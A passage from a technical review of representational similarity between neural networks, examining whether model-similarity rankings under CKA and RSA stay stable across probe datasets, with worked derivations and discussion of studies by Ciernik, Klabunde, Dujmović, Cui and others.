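The most recent of these papers, Wu and Khosla's *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026), is about scores. Wu and Khosla compared 16 models, from older encoder models and GPT-2 variants to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They represented each sentence by the average of its token vectors in the second-to-last layer, and used RSA with Spearman correlation. To test whether models agree only about broad differences in topic, they built groups of 50 sentences that share a particular property, then compared the average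 RSA within these groups with the RSA for a mixed set of 150 sentences.

| Sentences | What they have in common | Average RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | nothing in particular | 0.48 |
| Same task | the underlying task or correct response | 0.52 |
| Same meaning | the proposition, in different words | 0.50 |
| Same discourse | the surrounding context | 0.46 |
| Same relations | the relations described, with different entities | 0.44 |
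| Same syntax | the grammatical form, with different content | 0.33 |

In four of the five cases, narrowing the selection of sentences made little difference. The models agreed clearly less on sentences with the same grammatical form and unrelated content. In a separate experiment, Wu and Khosla gave both models text that was increasingly unlike normal language. The average RSA was 0.38 for lists of real words, 0.34 for grammatical sentences with invented content words, and 0.31 for lists of invented words. Natural sentences scored higher than all of these.

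The text therefore affects how similar language models look, but these results can't show whether it affects the ranking, because each figure is an average over model pairs. If the average falls from 0.48 to 0.33, every pair may have dropped by 0.15, which would leave the ranking unchanged. Or half the pairs may have dropped by 0.30 while the others didn't change, which could make the ranking very different.

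*Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2023) does report a correlation between rankings. Klabunde and colleagues compared 11 freely available models with about seven billion parameters each, including Llama, Falcon and GPT-J, on two sets of prompts. In the Winogrande prompts, which test common sense, the model has to fill in a blank in a sentence with one of two options. In the HumanEval prompts, it has to write code that does what a comment describes. Because the models divide text into tokens differently, the comparison used only the vector for each prompt's last token, taken from the last layer.

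The average Spearman correlation between model similarities on Winogrande and HumanEval was only 0.34. Under a joint normal distribution, this would mean that two model pairs keep their order just over 60% of the time. Under one of the measures, for example, GPT-J's scores were similar to those of the other models on Winogrande, but it stood out as dissimilar on HumanEval. Klabunde and colleagues had expected some difference of this kind because the models had seen different amounts of code in training.

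The difference between 0.34 for text and 0.756 for images does not show that rankings are less stable for text. The text study compares puzzles about everyday situations with programming tasks, which are very different inputs, perhaps as different as holiday photographs and tissue samples, whereas the vision average includes many pairs of similar datasets. The text study is also small. Its 11 models form 55 pairs, and each model appears in ten of them, so one model that behaves differently on code can shift 18% of the pairs. In the vision study, each model appears in only 3% of the pairs.

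The measures also gave different rankings on the same prompts. Klabunde and colleagues used four, including a nearest-neighbour score and orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one model's vectors to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. The average rank correlation between the four measures was 0.65 on HumanEval and 0.35 on Winogrande. On Winogrande, changing the measure altered the ranking about as much as changing the dataset did. Since all four measures are reasonable, it isn't clear which ranking we should expect to find again on other text.

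Studies of embedding models provide more detail about the top of the ranking. An embedding model turns a passage of text into a vector, so that a search system can find the passages closest to a user's query. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2024) compared 19 such models on five collections from a retrieval benchmark, covering subjects such as medicine, finance and scientific claims. The collections range from 3,600 to 171,000 documents. One of their aims was to find which open model is the closest substitute for a commercial one.

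Caspari and colleagues computed linear CKA for all 171 model pairs on each collection, but they present the scores as averages over the five. By these averages, most models are most similar to others from the same family, and three models from different developers (bge-large, UAE and mxbai) are almost identical. The separate scores would be enough to calculate ten correlations of the kind that Ciernik and colleagues use, providing a small but useful counterpart to the vision study.

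For individual collections, they instead report how far two models agree about search results. They took the ten passages that each model placed closest to a query and calculated the Jaccard similarity of the two sets, averaged over 25 queries. The results differ from model to model:

- **The group of three** stays together. Bge-large, UAE and mxbai have the highest scores, and they remain notably similar even on the two largest collections, where most other models retrieve almost entirely different passages.
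- **OpenAI's larger model** mostly keeps its closest partner, an open model based on Mistral, but the score changes greatly. It reaches about 0.6 on the smaller collections, which corresponds to seven or eight shared passages out of ten, and falls to 0.18, or about three passages, on the largest.
- **Cohere's model** has a different closest partner on every collection. Its average CKA suggests e5-large-v2 as a close match, but for the top ten results that model is only sometimes the closest.

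Scores are lower on large collections partly because more passages are candidates for the ten places. Size alone would lower the scores of all models and wouldn't necessarily change which models are most similar. The changes in Cohere's closest match are harder to interpret. They could reflect the subject matter, but with only 25 queries per collection, the order of several almost equally similar models could also change by chance. Repeating the comparison with different queries from the same collection would show how often that happens.

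## Does the training objective predict how stable the similarities are?

The relative similarities of self-supervised vision models are more consistent across datasets than those of supervised or image–text models. *Training objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2024), a preprint, called the objective "the most crucial factor" for consistency. The published version, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, changed this to "a crucial factor", which fits the evidence better. The pattern by objective is clear, but the objective partly varies with the training data. The groups may also differ in how wide a range their similarities cover, and that alone would change the correlations.

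### The most similar models are not the most consistent

The three training objectives form six groups of model pairs, and consistency is highest for pairs of two self-supervised models. It is also comparatively high for pairs with only one self-supervised model. Consistency is lower among the 30 supervised models and among the 14 image–text models, and lowest for pairs of an image–text model and a supervised model.

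Yet image–text models are the most similar to one another, whatever their architecture or training data. Self-supervised models resemble each other less on any single dataset. Models can be very similar even when their similarity ranking changes between datasets. Suppose three pairs of image–text models score 0.88, 0.85 and 0.83 on one dataset and 0.82, 0.86 and 0.87 on another. All six scores are high, but the order has reversed. Three self-supervised pairs might score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 on the first dataset and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 on the second. These scores are lower, but their order stays the same. The image–text group is therefore a good place to look for two models with similar representations, but a single dataset is a better guide to which of two pairs is closer when the models are self-supervised.

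The objective is also the attribute that best separates the models by similarity. Ciernik and colleagues used t-SNE, which places similar items close together in two dimensions, to map the 64 models for each of three datasets: ImageNet-1k, Flowers and PatchCamelyon. On all three maps, the image–text models and most of the self-supervised models form distinct clusters, while there is no obvious clustering by architecture or size. These maps are only a first indication, since t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between clusters.

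*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* offers a reason why a shared objective should make models similar. Its statistical model assumes that each input has a small set of attributes that are the same for every network, and that each network weights them in a way that depends partly on its objective. Two networks with the same objective should therefore weight the attributes similarly and represent much the same pairs of inputs as close together. This also fits the lower similarity among self-supervised models, because "self-supervised" covers many different tasks. However, this account only explains similarity on a given dataset and doesn't address whether a similarity ranking holds on another.

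The groups also differ on particular datasets. For pairs of self-supervised models, the rankings agree well across most datasets, with FGVC Aircraft as the exception. For pairs of one image–text and one supervised model, the rankings agree more among multi-domain datasets than among single-domain ones, and only weakly between the two categories. Pascal VOC 2007 counts as multi-domain, but its ranking for these pairs differs from those of ImageNet-1k and its subsets. Ciernik and colleagues suspect this is because each picture is cropped to a single object, which removes most of the background.

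Ciernik and colleagues also repeated the analysis separately for natural datasets and for specialised and structured ones. The objective remained the dominant factor in both groups. Pairs of one image–text model and one supervised model were less consistent across natural datasets than across the others, with a lower median and a higher variance, even though both kinds of model learned mainly from natural images. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that supervised models encode natural images through features closely tied to class labels, while image–text models use richer features shaped by language. On satellite or tissue images, both may have to rely on more general features. However, the seven specialised and structured datasets form only 21 dataset pairs, compared with 120 for the natural ones, so a few unusual datasets could strongly affect this comparison.

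### Architecture, size and training data

Ciernik and colleagues found no significant difference in consistency between transformers and convolutional networks. Pairs with one model of each type are slightly less consistent than pairs of the same type, possibly because the two architectures differ in what they learn most easily.

Size has a somewhat larger effect. Models in the same size class keep their relative similarities better than models from different classes, such as one below 100 million parameters and one above 400 million. But this effect may come entirely from the training objective. Seven of the ten largest models are image–text models, while the 32 smallest include 15 supervised models and only one image–text model. About a third of the pairs between these two groups (106 of 320) match an image–text model with a supervised one, which is the least consistent combination. Only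 3% of the pairs among the smallest models (15 of 496) do.

The same difficulty affects training data. Consistency is low and varies widely when one model was trained on ImageNet-21k and the other on a much larger dataset. But all the ImageNet-21k models are supervised, and most models trained on the larger datasets are image–text models. Ciernik and colleagues point out that consistency is not as low for the ImageNet-1k group, which was trained on similar images but includes models with different objectives. They conclude that the training data matters less than the objective. This is reasonable, but it depends on how comparable the ImageNet-1k group is, since sixteen of its models are self-supervised, and these are the most consistent models in the study.

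### The check with six anchor models

To control for architecture and size, Ciernik and colleagues compared each of six anchor models (a ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer for each of the three objectives) with every objective group. The transformers are OpenCLIP ViT-L, DINOv2 ViT-L and a supervised ViT-L.

Under linear CKA, the correlations were highest and varied least when the other models were self-supervised, even for image–text and supervised anchors. For example, the supervised ResNet-50's relative similarities to self-supervised models were more stable across datasets than its relative similarities to other supervised models. Correlations were weak between image–text anchors and supervised models, and between supervised anchors and image–text models. The pattern was the same for both architectures.

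This makes it unlikely that the anchor's architecture or size explains the main result. SimCLR and the supervised ResNet-50 are especially useful to compare because they have the same architecture and learned from the same photographs. For both, similarities to the self-supervised group are the most consistent across datasets.

However, the control fixes the architecture of only one model in each comparison, the anchor. Its partners are still the whole objective group, which differ in architecture, size and training data. An anchor's correlation with the supervised group is based on up to 30 models, including VGG networks, EfficientNets and Swin transformers. Its correlation with the self-supervised group is based on 19 or 20 others, nine of which (including SimCLR itself) are ResNet-50s. The anchor analysis shows most clearly that relative similarities *to self-supervised models* are stable,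 whichever anchor is used. That stability could be a property of self-supervised learning, or of this collection of self-supervised models.

### When the training images show scenes

In another experiment, Ciernik and colleagues held the objective fixed and changed the training data. They used two supervised versions of each of four convolutional architectures (AlexNet, DenseNet-161, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50), one trained on ImageNet-1k and the other on the scene photographs of Places365. They measured similarity consistency over the same 23 datasets.

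The Places365 scene models were more consistent with each other than the ImageNet-1k models were. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that training on a single domain leaves fewer good solutions than training on a broad set of classes, so the networks end up more alike. They warn that the scene models may be consistent because they share a specialised solution, not a general representation of reality. Adding the scene models did not greatly change the spread of correlations, which was similar for ImageNet-1k pairs, mixed pairs and all eight models together.

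So training data matters here, as Ciernik and colleagues say. This doesn't contradict their main analysis, which includes only general-purpose models. Those models' training datasets differ in size and number of classes, but nearly all cover a broad range of subjects. If the subject of the training images matters more than their number, the main analysis would mostly not detect its effect.

But the experiment is very small. Four models form six pairs, so each correlation within a group is computed from only six points. Even if those points were independent, a correlation of 0.76 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.97. Each group has 253 such correlations, which makes the median steadier, but they all come from the same few networks. AlexNet, by far the oldest architecture, appears in half of the pairs. If its Places365 version differs more from the other three models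 than its ImageNet-1k version does, that could account for much of the difference between the groups. Training several copies of each network from different random weights would show whether the result holds.

The experiment responded to *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024). Ciernik and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that training data is a key driver of similarity between models, potentially more important than architecture, objective or similarity measure. That would partly conflict with a study that treats the objective as the most important factor.

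Conwell and colleagues instead measured how well a model predicts activity in the human visual system. They tested 224 models against large-scale fMRI data, choosing the models so that they could compare one property at a time. In an earlier version, *Large scale benchmarking of diverse artificial vision models*, they report that convolutional networks and transformers predict the brain about equally well when other factors are the same. So do models with purely visual contrastive training and models that learn to match images with text. According to *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), their main finding was that the variety of a model's "visual diet", the images it learned from, was the most consistent determinant of alignment with the brain.

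Two models can predict the brain equally well and still differ a lot from each other. Each may share a different part of its representation with the brain, or both may share the same part and differ in the rest. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, provide evidence that models share the same part. They found that networks with different architectures, tasks and training data have a common set of dimensions, and that these dimensions are also the ones that best match the brain. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions hardly changed its similarity to the brain. If models do share the same part, a change of objective could alter much of a network's representation without affecting its brain score. Conwell and colleagues' result is then compatible with a strong effect of the objective on similarity between models, and it doesn't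 tell us much about whether that similarity is consistent across probe datasets.

### Does the result depend on the similarity measure?

Ciernik and colleagues recomputed the consistency values with two other measures. With one of them, RSA with Spearman correlation, the differences between objectives followed the same pattern as with linear CKA, even though individual consistency values from RSA and linear CKA correlate only moderately.

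The second measure was CKA with a narrow RBF kernel ($\sigma=0.2$). The objective was still a main influence, and architecture and size still mattered less. But two orderings changed:

- Pairs of supervised models became more consistent than pairs of image–text models.
- Models trained on ImageNet-21k became more consistent with each other than models trained on ImageNet-1k, whereas under linear CKA the ImageNet-1k models were the more consistent.

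Ciernik and colleagues think the labels may explain the second change. ImageNet-21k has 21,843 classes, and 76.71% of them are at the lowest level of WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. They put the share for ImageNet-1k at 65%. A network needs fine detail to tell many narrow classes apart, and the narrow kernel measures fine detail. Which models are in each group may also contribute. The ImageNet-21k group includes several closely related models, such as four versions of BEiT. Models from the same family are likely to be most similar to each other on almost any dataset, which would make this small group look consistent.

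The anchor models gave a similar result. Under the narrow kernel, the consistency of the image–text anchors varied widely, whichever objective group they were compared with. So image–text models may arrange images in broadly the same way, while their finer structure depends more on the dataset. The objective therefore matters whichever measure we use, but which objectives rank second and last depends on whether we look at coarse or fine structure.

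### Three possible explanations

Ciernik and colleagues favor the explanation that supervised and image–text models learn features that fit the categories in their training data. A network trained to separate dog breeds needs features for dog breeds, and these may respond unpredictably to a dataset without dogs. Self-supervised models don't have to learn explicit categories, so their features may suit many kinds of image.

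The agreement among multi-domain datasets for image–text and supervised pairs supports this, because those datasets contain many of the categories the models learned. The Places365 result is evidence against it. Models that learned only scene categories have seen few of the categories in the 23 datasets, so their similarities should be especially unstable, but they were more stable than those of the ImageNet-1k models. Ciernik and colleagues explain this by arguing that a narrow domain has fewer good solutions, which is plausible but is a different mechanism. If narrow training can make similarities either less or more stable, we need to know when each effect is stronger.

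A direct test would train the same architecture on the same photographs with detailed labels, coarse labels or no labels, with enough variants of each to compare many pairs. It could also leave some categories out of the labels. If the explanation is right, the supervised models' relative similarities should carry over well between datasets of labelled categories and poorly to datasets of the omitted categories. The self-supervised models should show no such difference.

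Another possibility is that the layers aren't comparable. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that the representations they took from self-supervised models are further from the models' task behaviour. The layer is often in the same place in the network. It is the average pooling layer for both SimCLR and the supervised ResNet-50, and the final normalisation layer for both self-supervised and supervised vision transformers. But what follows that layer during training differs. In the supervised ResNet-50, a single classification layer follows, so the representation has to separate the classes almost by itself. SimCLR passes the representation through a small additional network, and only that network's output has to meet the training objective. For most of the image–text models, the objective compares the representation directly with the caption's vector.

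To test this, a researcher could take supervised and image–text representations from earlier layers, and self-supervised ones from the additional network, then compute consistency again. If the layer is responsible, the gap should shrink or reverse. Matching layers by number wouldn't be enough. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024) reports that networks with the same architecture but different objectives and data organise their intermediate layers very differently, even when they perform similarly on later tasks. It found, for instance, that CLIP's layers line up in order with stages of the visual brain, while those of models trained for classification or segmentation only partly do. It would be safer to compute consistency at many depths for every model and compare the curves.

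The remaining explanation for the high consistency is the variety of self-supervised tasks. One network predicts how far an image has been rotated (RotNet), one solves jigsaw puzzles made from image pieces, three fill in hidden patches (MAE), and several match different views of the same photograph, whereas supervised models all learn to classify. Ciernik and colleagues mention this variety as another possible reason but don't say how it would work. It would probably make the order of the pairs easy to preserve because networks with very different tasks are far apart on any dataset and networks with nearly the same task are close together.

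This explanation is the easiest to test, because testing it requires no new models. Excluding RotNet and the jigsaw network, for example, would leave seven self-supervised ResNet-50s, which form 21 pairs. If their consistency remained well above that of an equally small and uniform set of supervised networks, the variety of tasks couldn't be the whole reason.

### Objective and training data overlap

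The models were not assigned to objectives at random. Developers trained them for their own purposes, and those who trained image–text models used far more data:

| Objective | ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k | 142 to 700 million images | Billions of image–text pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-supervised | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Image–text | 0 | 7 | 7 |

In each of the 420 pairs of an image–text model and a supervised model, therefore, one model was trained on a web-scale collection and the other on a version of ImageNet. The low consistency of these pairs could come from the objectives, the data, or both, and we cannot tell which from these pairs alone. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap between objective and training data may confound their analysis. But they use it mainly to discount the effect of training data, when it is just as good a reason to doubt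 the effect of the objective.

There is better evidence that self-supervised models are more consistent than supervised models. Sixteen of the 20 self-supervised models and most of the supervised models learned from ImageNet-1k. Comparing only these models would hold the training images fixed and still leave 120 pairs of self-supervised models. Ciernik and colleagues don't report this comparison because they grouped the models by one attribute at a time, but their similarity scores would be enough to make it.

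For image–text models, we need networks that learned from the same images with different objectives. Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) use several such sets in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*. They broke down each of 162 models' similarity structure on 22,248 object photographs into 50 dimensions, then measured how often each dimension reappears in other models, which they call universality. One set contains nine vision transformers trained on the YFCC15M image–text collection, some by contrasting views of images (SimCLR), some by matching images with captions (CLIP) and some by doing both (SLIP). Ciernik and colleagues' method could separate the effect of the objective from that of the data in such a set. But nine models divided among three objectives leave only a handful of pairs per group, so the test would need many more training runs.

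Two other comparisons by Mahner and colleagues suggest that the objective can matter when other factors are held constant. They examined 25 ResNet-50s that learned different visual tasks from the same images. The type of task had a large effect on universality, which was highest for recognising objects and scenes, followed by tasks about three-dimensional structure, geometry and two-dimensional image properties. By contrast, they found no significant effect of architecture among 64 ImageNet-1k classifiers. Across the full set of models, however, they conclude that neither the objective nor any other single design choice accounts for universality. The 25 task-specific models also scored well below the typical model in the study. Universality measures similarity between models, not the stability of that similarity, so a model could share many dimensions with others and still change its place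 in a similarity ranking from one dataset to the next.

The most reliable design would vary each factor separately during training. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) did this with DINOv3, a family of self-supervised transformers. The study trained versions that differ in architecture, training recipe and type of data, and compared their representations with the brain's. A similar family that also included supervised and image–text training could show how much each factor contributes to consistency. Training such a family would be expensive, but models much smaller than the largest of the 64 might be enough.

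### Correlation depends on spread

Even with perfectly matched training data, comparing correlations between groups has a problem. Suppose, as before, that each pair's score is the sum of a lasting similarity and an independent effect of the dataset. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the lasting similarities within a group of pairs, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the dataset effects. The expected correlation between two datasets is then

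$$\rho=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

The following numbers are made up for illustration. In all three groups, the dataset typically moves a pair's score by 0.05.

| Spread of lasting similarities ($\tau$) | Dataset effect ($\sigma$) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The correlation makes the first group look very consistent, but not the last, although individual scores are equally stable in both. Statisticians call this restriction of range. The order of the pairs is harder to preserve when their scores are close together, and the correlation correctly reflects that. It doesn't show that models in the last group respond more unpredictably to new data.

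There are good reasons to suspect the groups differ in this way. Image–text models form a cluster of generally high similarities, so pairs have less room to differ. The self-supervised group mixes very different tasks. Mahner and colleagues found that, among ten self-supervised ResNet-50s, those with contrastive objectives had more universal dimensions than those with tasks such as rotation and jigsaw puzzles, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. If the rotation and jigsaw networks do share less with other models, they would have low similarity to almost any other model on almost any dataset, which would widen the group's spread of similarities.

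A wide spread would also explain why supervised and image–text anchors are more consistent with self-supervised models than with models of their own kind. Whatever the anchor, some self-supervised models would be clearly closer to it than others. The category explanation fits this result less easily, because if an image–text model's features depend on the dataset, its similarities to self-supervised models should be unstable too, unless they all rise and fall together.

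The same cause could explain why architecture seems unimportant. Convolutional networks and transformers each include models trained with all three objectives, so both groups probably contain a wide range of similarities. Grouping models by objective removes much of that range, possibly more for some objectives than for others.

However, some evidence doesn't depend on correlations. In the block of mainly supervised models, scores for the same pair vary a lot across datasets. Restriction of range can't explain this, because the standard deviation of one pair's scores doesn't depend on how much the pairs differ from each other. But that standard deviation includes shifts that affect all pairs equally, which wouldn't change their ranking.

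A reanalysis of the existing similarity scores could separate these effects. For each objective group, one could fit

$$s_{iD}=\mu_D+t_i+e_{iD}$$

where $s_{iD}$ is the score of pair *i* on dataset *D*, $\mu_D$ is the group's average on that dataset, $t_i$ is the pair's lasting deviation from the average, and $e_{iD}$ is what remains. The spread of $t_i$ estimates $\tau$, and the spread of $e_{iD}$ estimates $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is clearly smallest for self-supervised pairs, their similarities are more stable in the sense that Ciernik and colleagues intend. If $\sigma$ is about the same in every group and only $\tau$ differs, the objective predicts how varied a group of models is, not how stable its similarities are.

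Scores vary most for pairs of moderate similarity, so the groups should also be compared at the same level of similarity. One could use half of the datasets to select pairs from each group with the same range of average similarities, then calculate the correlations on the other half. This split keeps the same chance fluctuations in the scores from affecting both which pairs are selected and how consistent they appear. Resampling whole model families would then show how uncertain the remaining differences between groups are.

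## Why does the choice of probe data change which models look alike?

Two models may process some input features alike and others differently. The probe dataset determines how much each feature counts toward their measured similarity, so changing the dataset can change the ranking. A short calculation shows how this happens for linear CKA.

### Features that vary more count for more

Suppose that every picture has *m* features, such as an animal's shape and its colour, and that these are uncorrelated across the dataset. Feature *j* has variance $v_j$. Model *f* multiplies this feature by a gain $a_j$, and model *g* multiplies it by a gain $b_j$. If the matrix $Z$ holds the centred feature values for *n* pictures, the two models' representations are $X=Z\,\mathrm{diag}(a)$ and $Y=Z\,\mathrm{diag}(b)$. (Either model may also rotate its vectors, which CKA ignores.) Because the features are uncorrelated,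 $Z^\top Z=n\,\mathrm{diag}(v)$, and therefore

$$Y^\top X=n\,\mathrm{diag}(a_jb_jv_j),\qquad X^\top X=n\,\mathrm{diag}(a_j^2v_j),\qquad Y^\top Y=n\,\mathrm{diag}(b_j^2v_j)$$

Putting these into the formula for linear CKA gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}(f,g)=\frac{\sum_j (a_j^2v_j)(b_j^2v_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (a_j^2v_j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (b_j^2v_j)^2}}$$

This is the cosine similarity between two lists of numbers, one for each model. Each entry is the model's squared gain on a feature times that feature's variance in the dataset. Since the variance appears in both lists, doubling it multiplies the feature's term in the numerator by four.

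Suppose three models respond to two features, shape and colour. Their squared gains for shape and colour are (1, 1) for model F, (4, 1) for G and (1, 4) for H, so G responds more strongly to shape and H to colour. On a dataset where shape has variance 2 and colour has variance 1, multiplying each squared gain by the feature's variance gives the lists (2, 1) for F, (8, 1) for G and (2, 4) for H. The score of F and G is then $17/(\sqrt5\sqrt{65})=0.94$, and the score of F and H is $8/(\sqrt5\sqrt{20})=0.80$. On a second dataset, where the variances are swapped, the two scores also swap, so F is more similar to H than to G.

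| Pair | Shape varies more (2 and 1) | Colour varies more (1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|
| F and G | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| F and H | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| G and H | 0.55 | 0.55 |

F is most similar to G on the first dataset and to H on the second, although the models haven't changed. The order flips as soon as colour varies more than shape, so even a small difference between datasets can change the ranking. The Pearson correlation between the two columns is still 0.73, close to the average that Ciernik and colleagues measured between real datasets, but with just three pairs this example is only an illustration.

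A feature that doesn't vary drops out of the comparison. If every picture shows the same colour, only the first entry of each list remains, and all three models score 1 with each other. A narrow dataset can therefore make models look identical because it doesn't vary the features on which they differ.

The formula also gives a reason why similarity should vary most across datasets for moderately similar pairs, as Ciernik and colleagues found. Whatever the variances are, two models score 1 if their squared gains are proportional and 0 if they respond to entirely different features, so the score depends on the data only for pairs in between.

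Real networks do much more than rescale a fixed set of features, so the formula won't predict their scores exactly. The effect occurs in RSA as well as CKA. The squared Euclidean distance between two pictures in model *f* is $\sum_j a_j^2(z_j-z_j')^2$, where $z_j$ and $z_j'$ are their values for feature $j$, so the features that vary most also dominate the distances that RSA compares.

### Features that occur together

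In real datasets, features are correlated. Suppose one model represents each picture by a single number that depends only on shape, and another by a single number that depends only on colour. Linear CKA equals the squared correlation between those numbers. The models therefore score 0 on a dataset where the numbers are uncorrelated and 0.81 on one where they correlate at 0.9, although the models respond to different features in both cases.

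Correlations between features in the probe data can also reverse a ranking. If a third model responds only to texture, and shape correlates at 0.9 with colour but at 0.3 with texture, the shape model scores 0.81 with the colour model and 0.09 with the texture model. On a dataset where the two correlations are swapped, the scores swap too, and the shape model is more similar to the texture model.

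*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes a mimic effect, in which different systems look alike because of such a coincidence in the data, and a modulation effect, in which their similarity depends on the inputs. The paper demonstrates both with two artificial systems that receive points in a plane. In one, the similarity of two points depends on the straight-line distance between them, and in the other, it depends only on the angle between their directions from the origin. For two clusters of points around (1, 8) and (8, 1), distance and angle are correlated, so the two systems' similarity tables correlate strongly. Clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8) are just as far apart but lie in the same direction from the origin, so the correlation is low.

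They then produced the effect in trained networks. One VGG-16, a convolutional network, was trained to classify the ordinary photographs of CIFAR-10. Three others were trained on copies with a single added pixel whose position indicated the category. These three relied completely on the pixel, classifying images perfectly with it and performing near chance without it. In one network's training images, categories that the ordinary network placed close together also had pixels close together. For the other two, the pixel distances were unrelated or negatively related to the ordinary network's distances.

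On unaltered photographs, all three pixel networks had similarly low RSA scores with the ordinary network. When the test images contained the pixel, the network with matching pixel positions scored about as high as a second ordinary network would, while the other two scored much lower, so three roughly tied pairs now had a clear order. Dujmović and colleagues deliberately made this a favourable case by searching for pixel positions that matched the ordinary network's distances almost perfectly. They also computed these scores from just 50 images, the five most typical of each category, which makes differences between categories more prominent.

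In a later experiment, they skipped this search and arranged the pixels by hand in a simple hierarchy, with animate categories closer to each other than to inanimate ones, and faces closer to each other than to bodies. The resulting network matched recordings from the human visual cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did. The match was significantly worse when the pixel positions were random.

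Natural photographs have a similar hierarchy. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles an aeroplane, so a network that relies on texture and one that relies on shape could produce much the same table. Dujmović and colleagues consider it plausible that this inflates published scores, but they acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether any existing dataset has the problem. Standard remedies such as cross-validation may not help, because a coincidence found throughout the dataset is also present in the held-out data.

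### Similarity inherited from the pixels

Even an untrained network with random weights usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs, such as two images with nearly identical pixels, at least in its early layers. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, argue that this inflates both CKA and RSA scores, because every network's table of similarities between inputs partly reproduces the table computed from the raw inputs.

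Their illustration measures first-layer similarity within two pairs of networks, using 20 CIFAR-10 images. One pair is two ResNet-18s whose weights they had scrambled with random noise. The other is a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10. The scrambled pair scored 0.99 and the trained pair 0.95. Using so few images can also inflate CKA through finite-sample error, but that alone wouldn't explain why the scrambled pair scored higher.

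The correction that Cui and colleagues propose removes whatever a linear regression can predict from the inputs. Let $K^0$ be the table of similarities between the raw images and $K$ the table for a network's representations. The corrected table is

$$K'=K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\langle K^0,K\rangle}{\langle K^0,K^0\rangle}$$

where the angle brackets stand for multiplying the tables entry by entry and adding up the results. They do this for both networks and compare the two corrected tables. (CKA requires tables without negative eigenvalues, so they remove these first.) After the correction, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

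A simplified case shows how the probe data can change which models look alike. Suppose each table is a vector with two perpendicular parts, one inherited from the pixels and one added by the network. In two random networks, the inherited part is three times as long as the added part, and the added parts are unrelated, so the tables have a cosine of 9/10, or 0.90. In two trained networks, both parts have length 1 and the added parts have a cosine of 0.6, so the tables have a cosine of 1.6/2, or 0.80. On a dataset where the inherited parts are only a third as long, the random pair falls to 0.50 and the trained pair to 0.64, which reverses their order.

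Cui and colleagues tested the correction in several ways:

- **Telling trained networks from random ones.** They compared 50 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on ImageNet, block by block, and asked whether each score was clearly higher than the scores between random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks, ordinary CKA identified none of the 50 pairs when the random networks came from added noise, and 28% when they came from shuffled weights. Corrected CKA identified all of them. In the last four blocks, both versions failed almost completely.
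- **Keeping the order across datasets.** They made six increasingly noisy copies of a trained ResNet-18, which should be less and less similar to the original on any data. They then measured the similarities on 19 versions of CIFAR-10, each with a different kind of image corruption. The correction raised the share of neighbouring copies that CKA clearly separated from 18% to 29%.
- **Matching the distance between languages.** They trained copies of a multilingual text model further on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian. A copy should differ more from the original the further its language is from English. Ordinary CKA had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the similarity of the languages, and corrected CKA had one of 0.92.
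- **Predicting accuracy on corrupted images.** Here the average rank correlation hardly changed, from 0.139 to 0.145.

The second test comes closest to measuring whether rankings hold, but it is stricter. Cui and colleagues counted two copies as separated only if the confidence intervals of their average scores didn't overlap. A corruption that lowers all six scores equally widens those intervals without changing the order. The low percentages therefore show that scores vary a lot between corruptions, and the ranking may be more stable than the percentages suggest.

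The correction can also remove too much. Suppose two networks have learned to group photographs by background, because boats appear on water and aeroplanes in the sky. Photographs with similar backgrounds also have similar pixels, so the regression removes much of the similarity between the networks. It can't separate the similarity they learned from the similarity already present in the pixels. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether we want to know how similar two representations are or how similarly training has changed them.

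In deeper layers, the correction may instead remove too little, because the influence of the pixels is no longer simply additive. Cui and colleagues also tried subtracting the previous layer's table. This improved detection in some deep blocks, but it also discards what the earlier layers computed. Ciernik and colleagues took their representations from late layers, where the original correction helps least, so using that correction probably wouldn't make their rankings much more stable.

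### Networks that work equally well but look different

The data can also make networks look less alike than they are. One cause is symmetry, as Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*. A symmetry is a change to the inputs that leaves their distribution the same, such as rotation when every orientation is equally common.

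The simplest example is a network of four neurons whose input is a direction on a circle. The neurons' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and each neuron is inactive for inputs more than 90 degrees from its preferred direction. Rotating all four preferred directions by any offset $\varphi$ makes no difference to what the network can do, because we can still recover the input perfectly from the four activations. But the offset does change the similarity between inputs. If the inputs are at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the similarity between two neighboring inputs is $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$ for offsets between 0 and 90 degrees, which ranges from 0 to 0.5.

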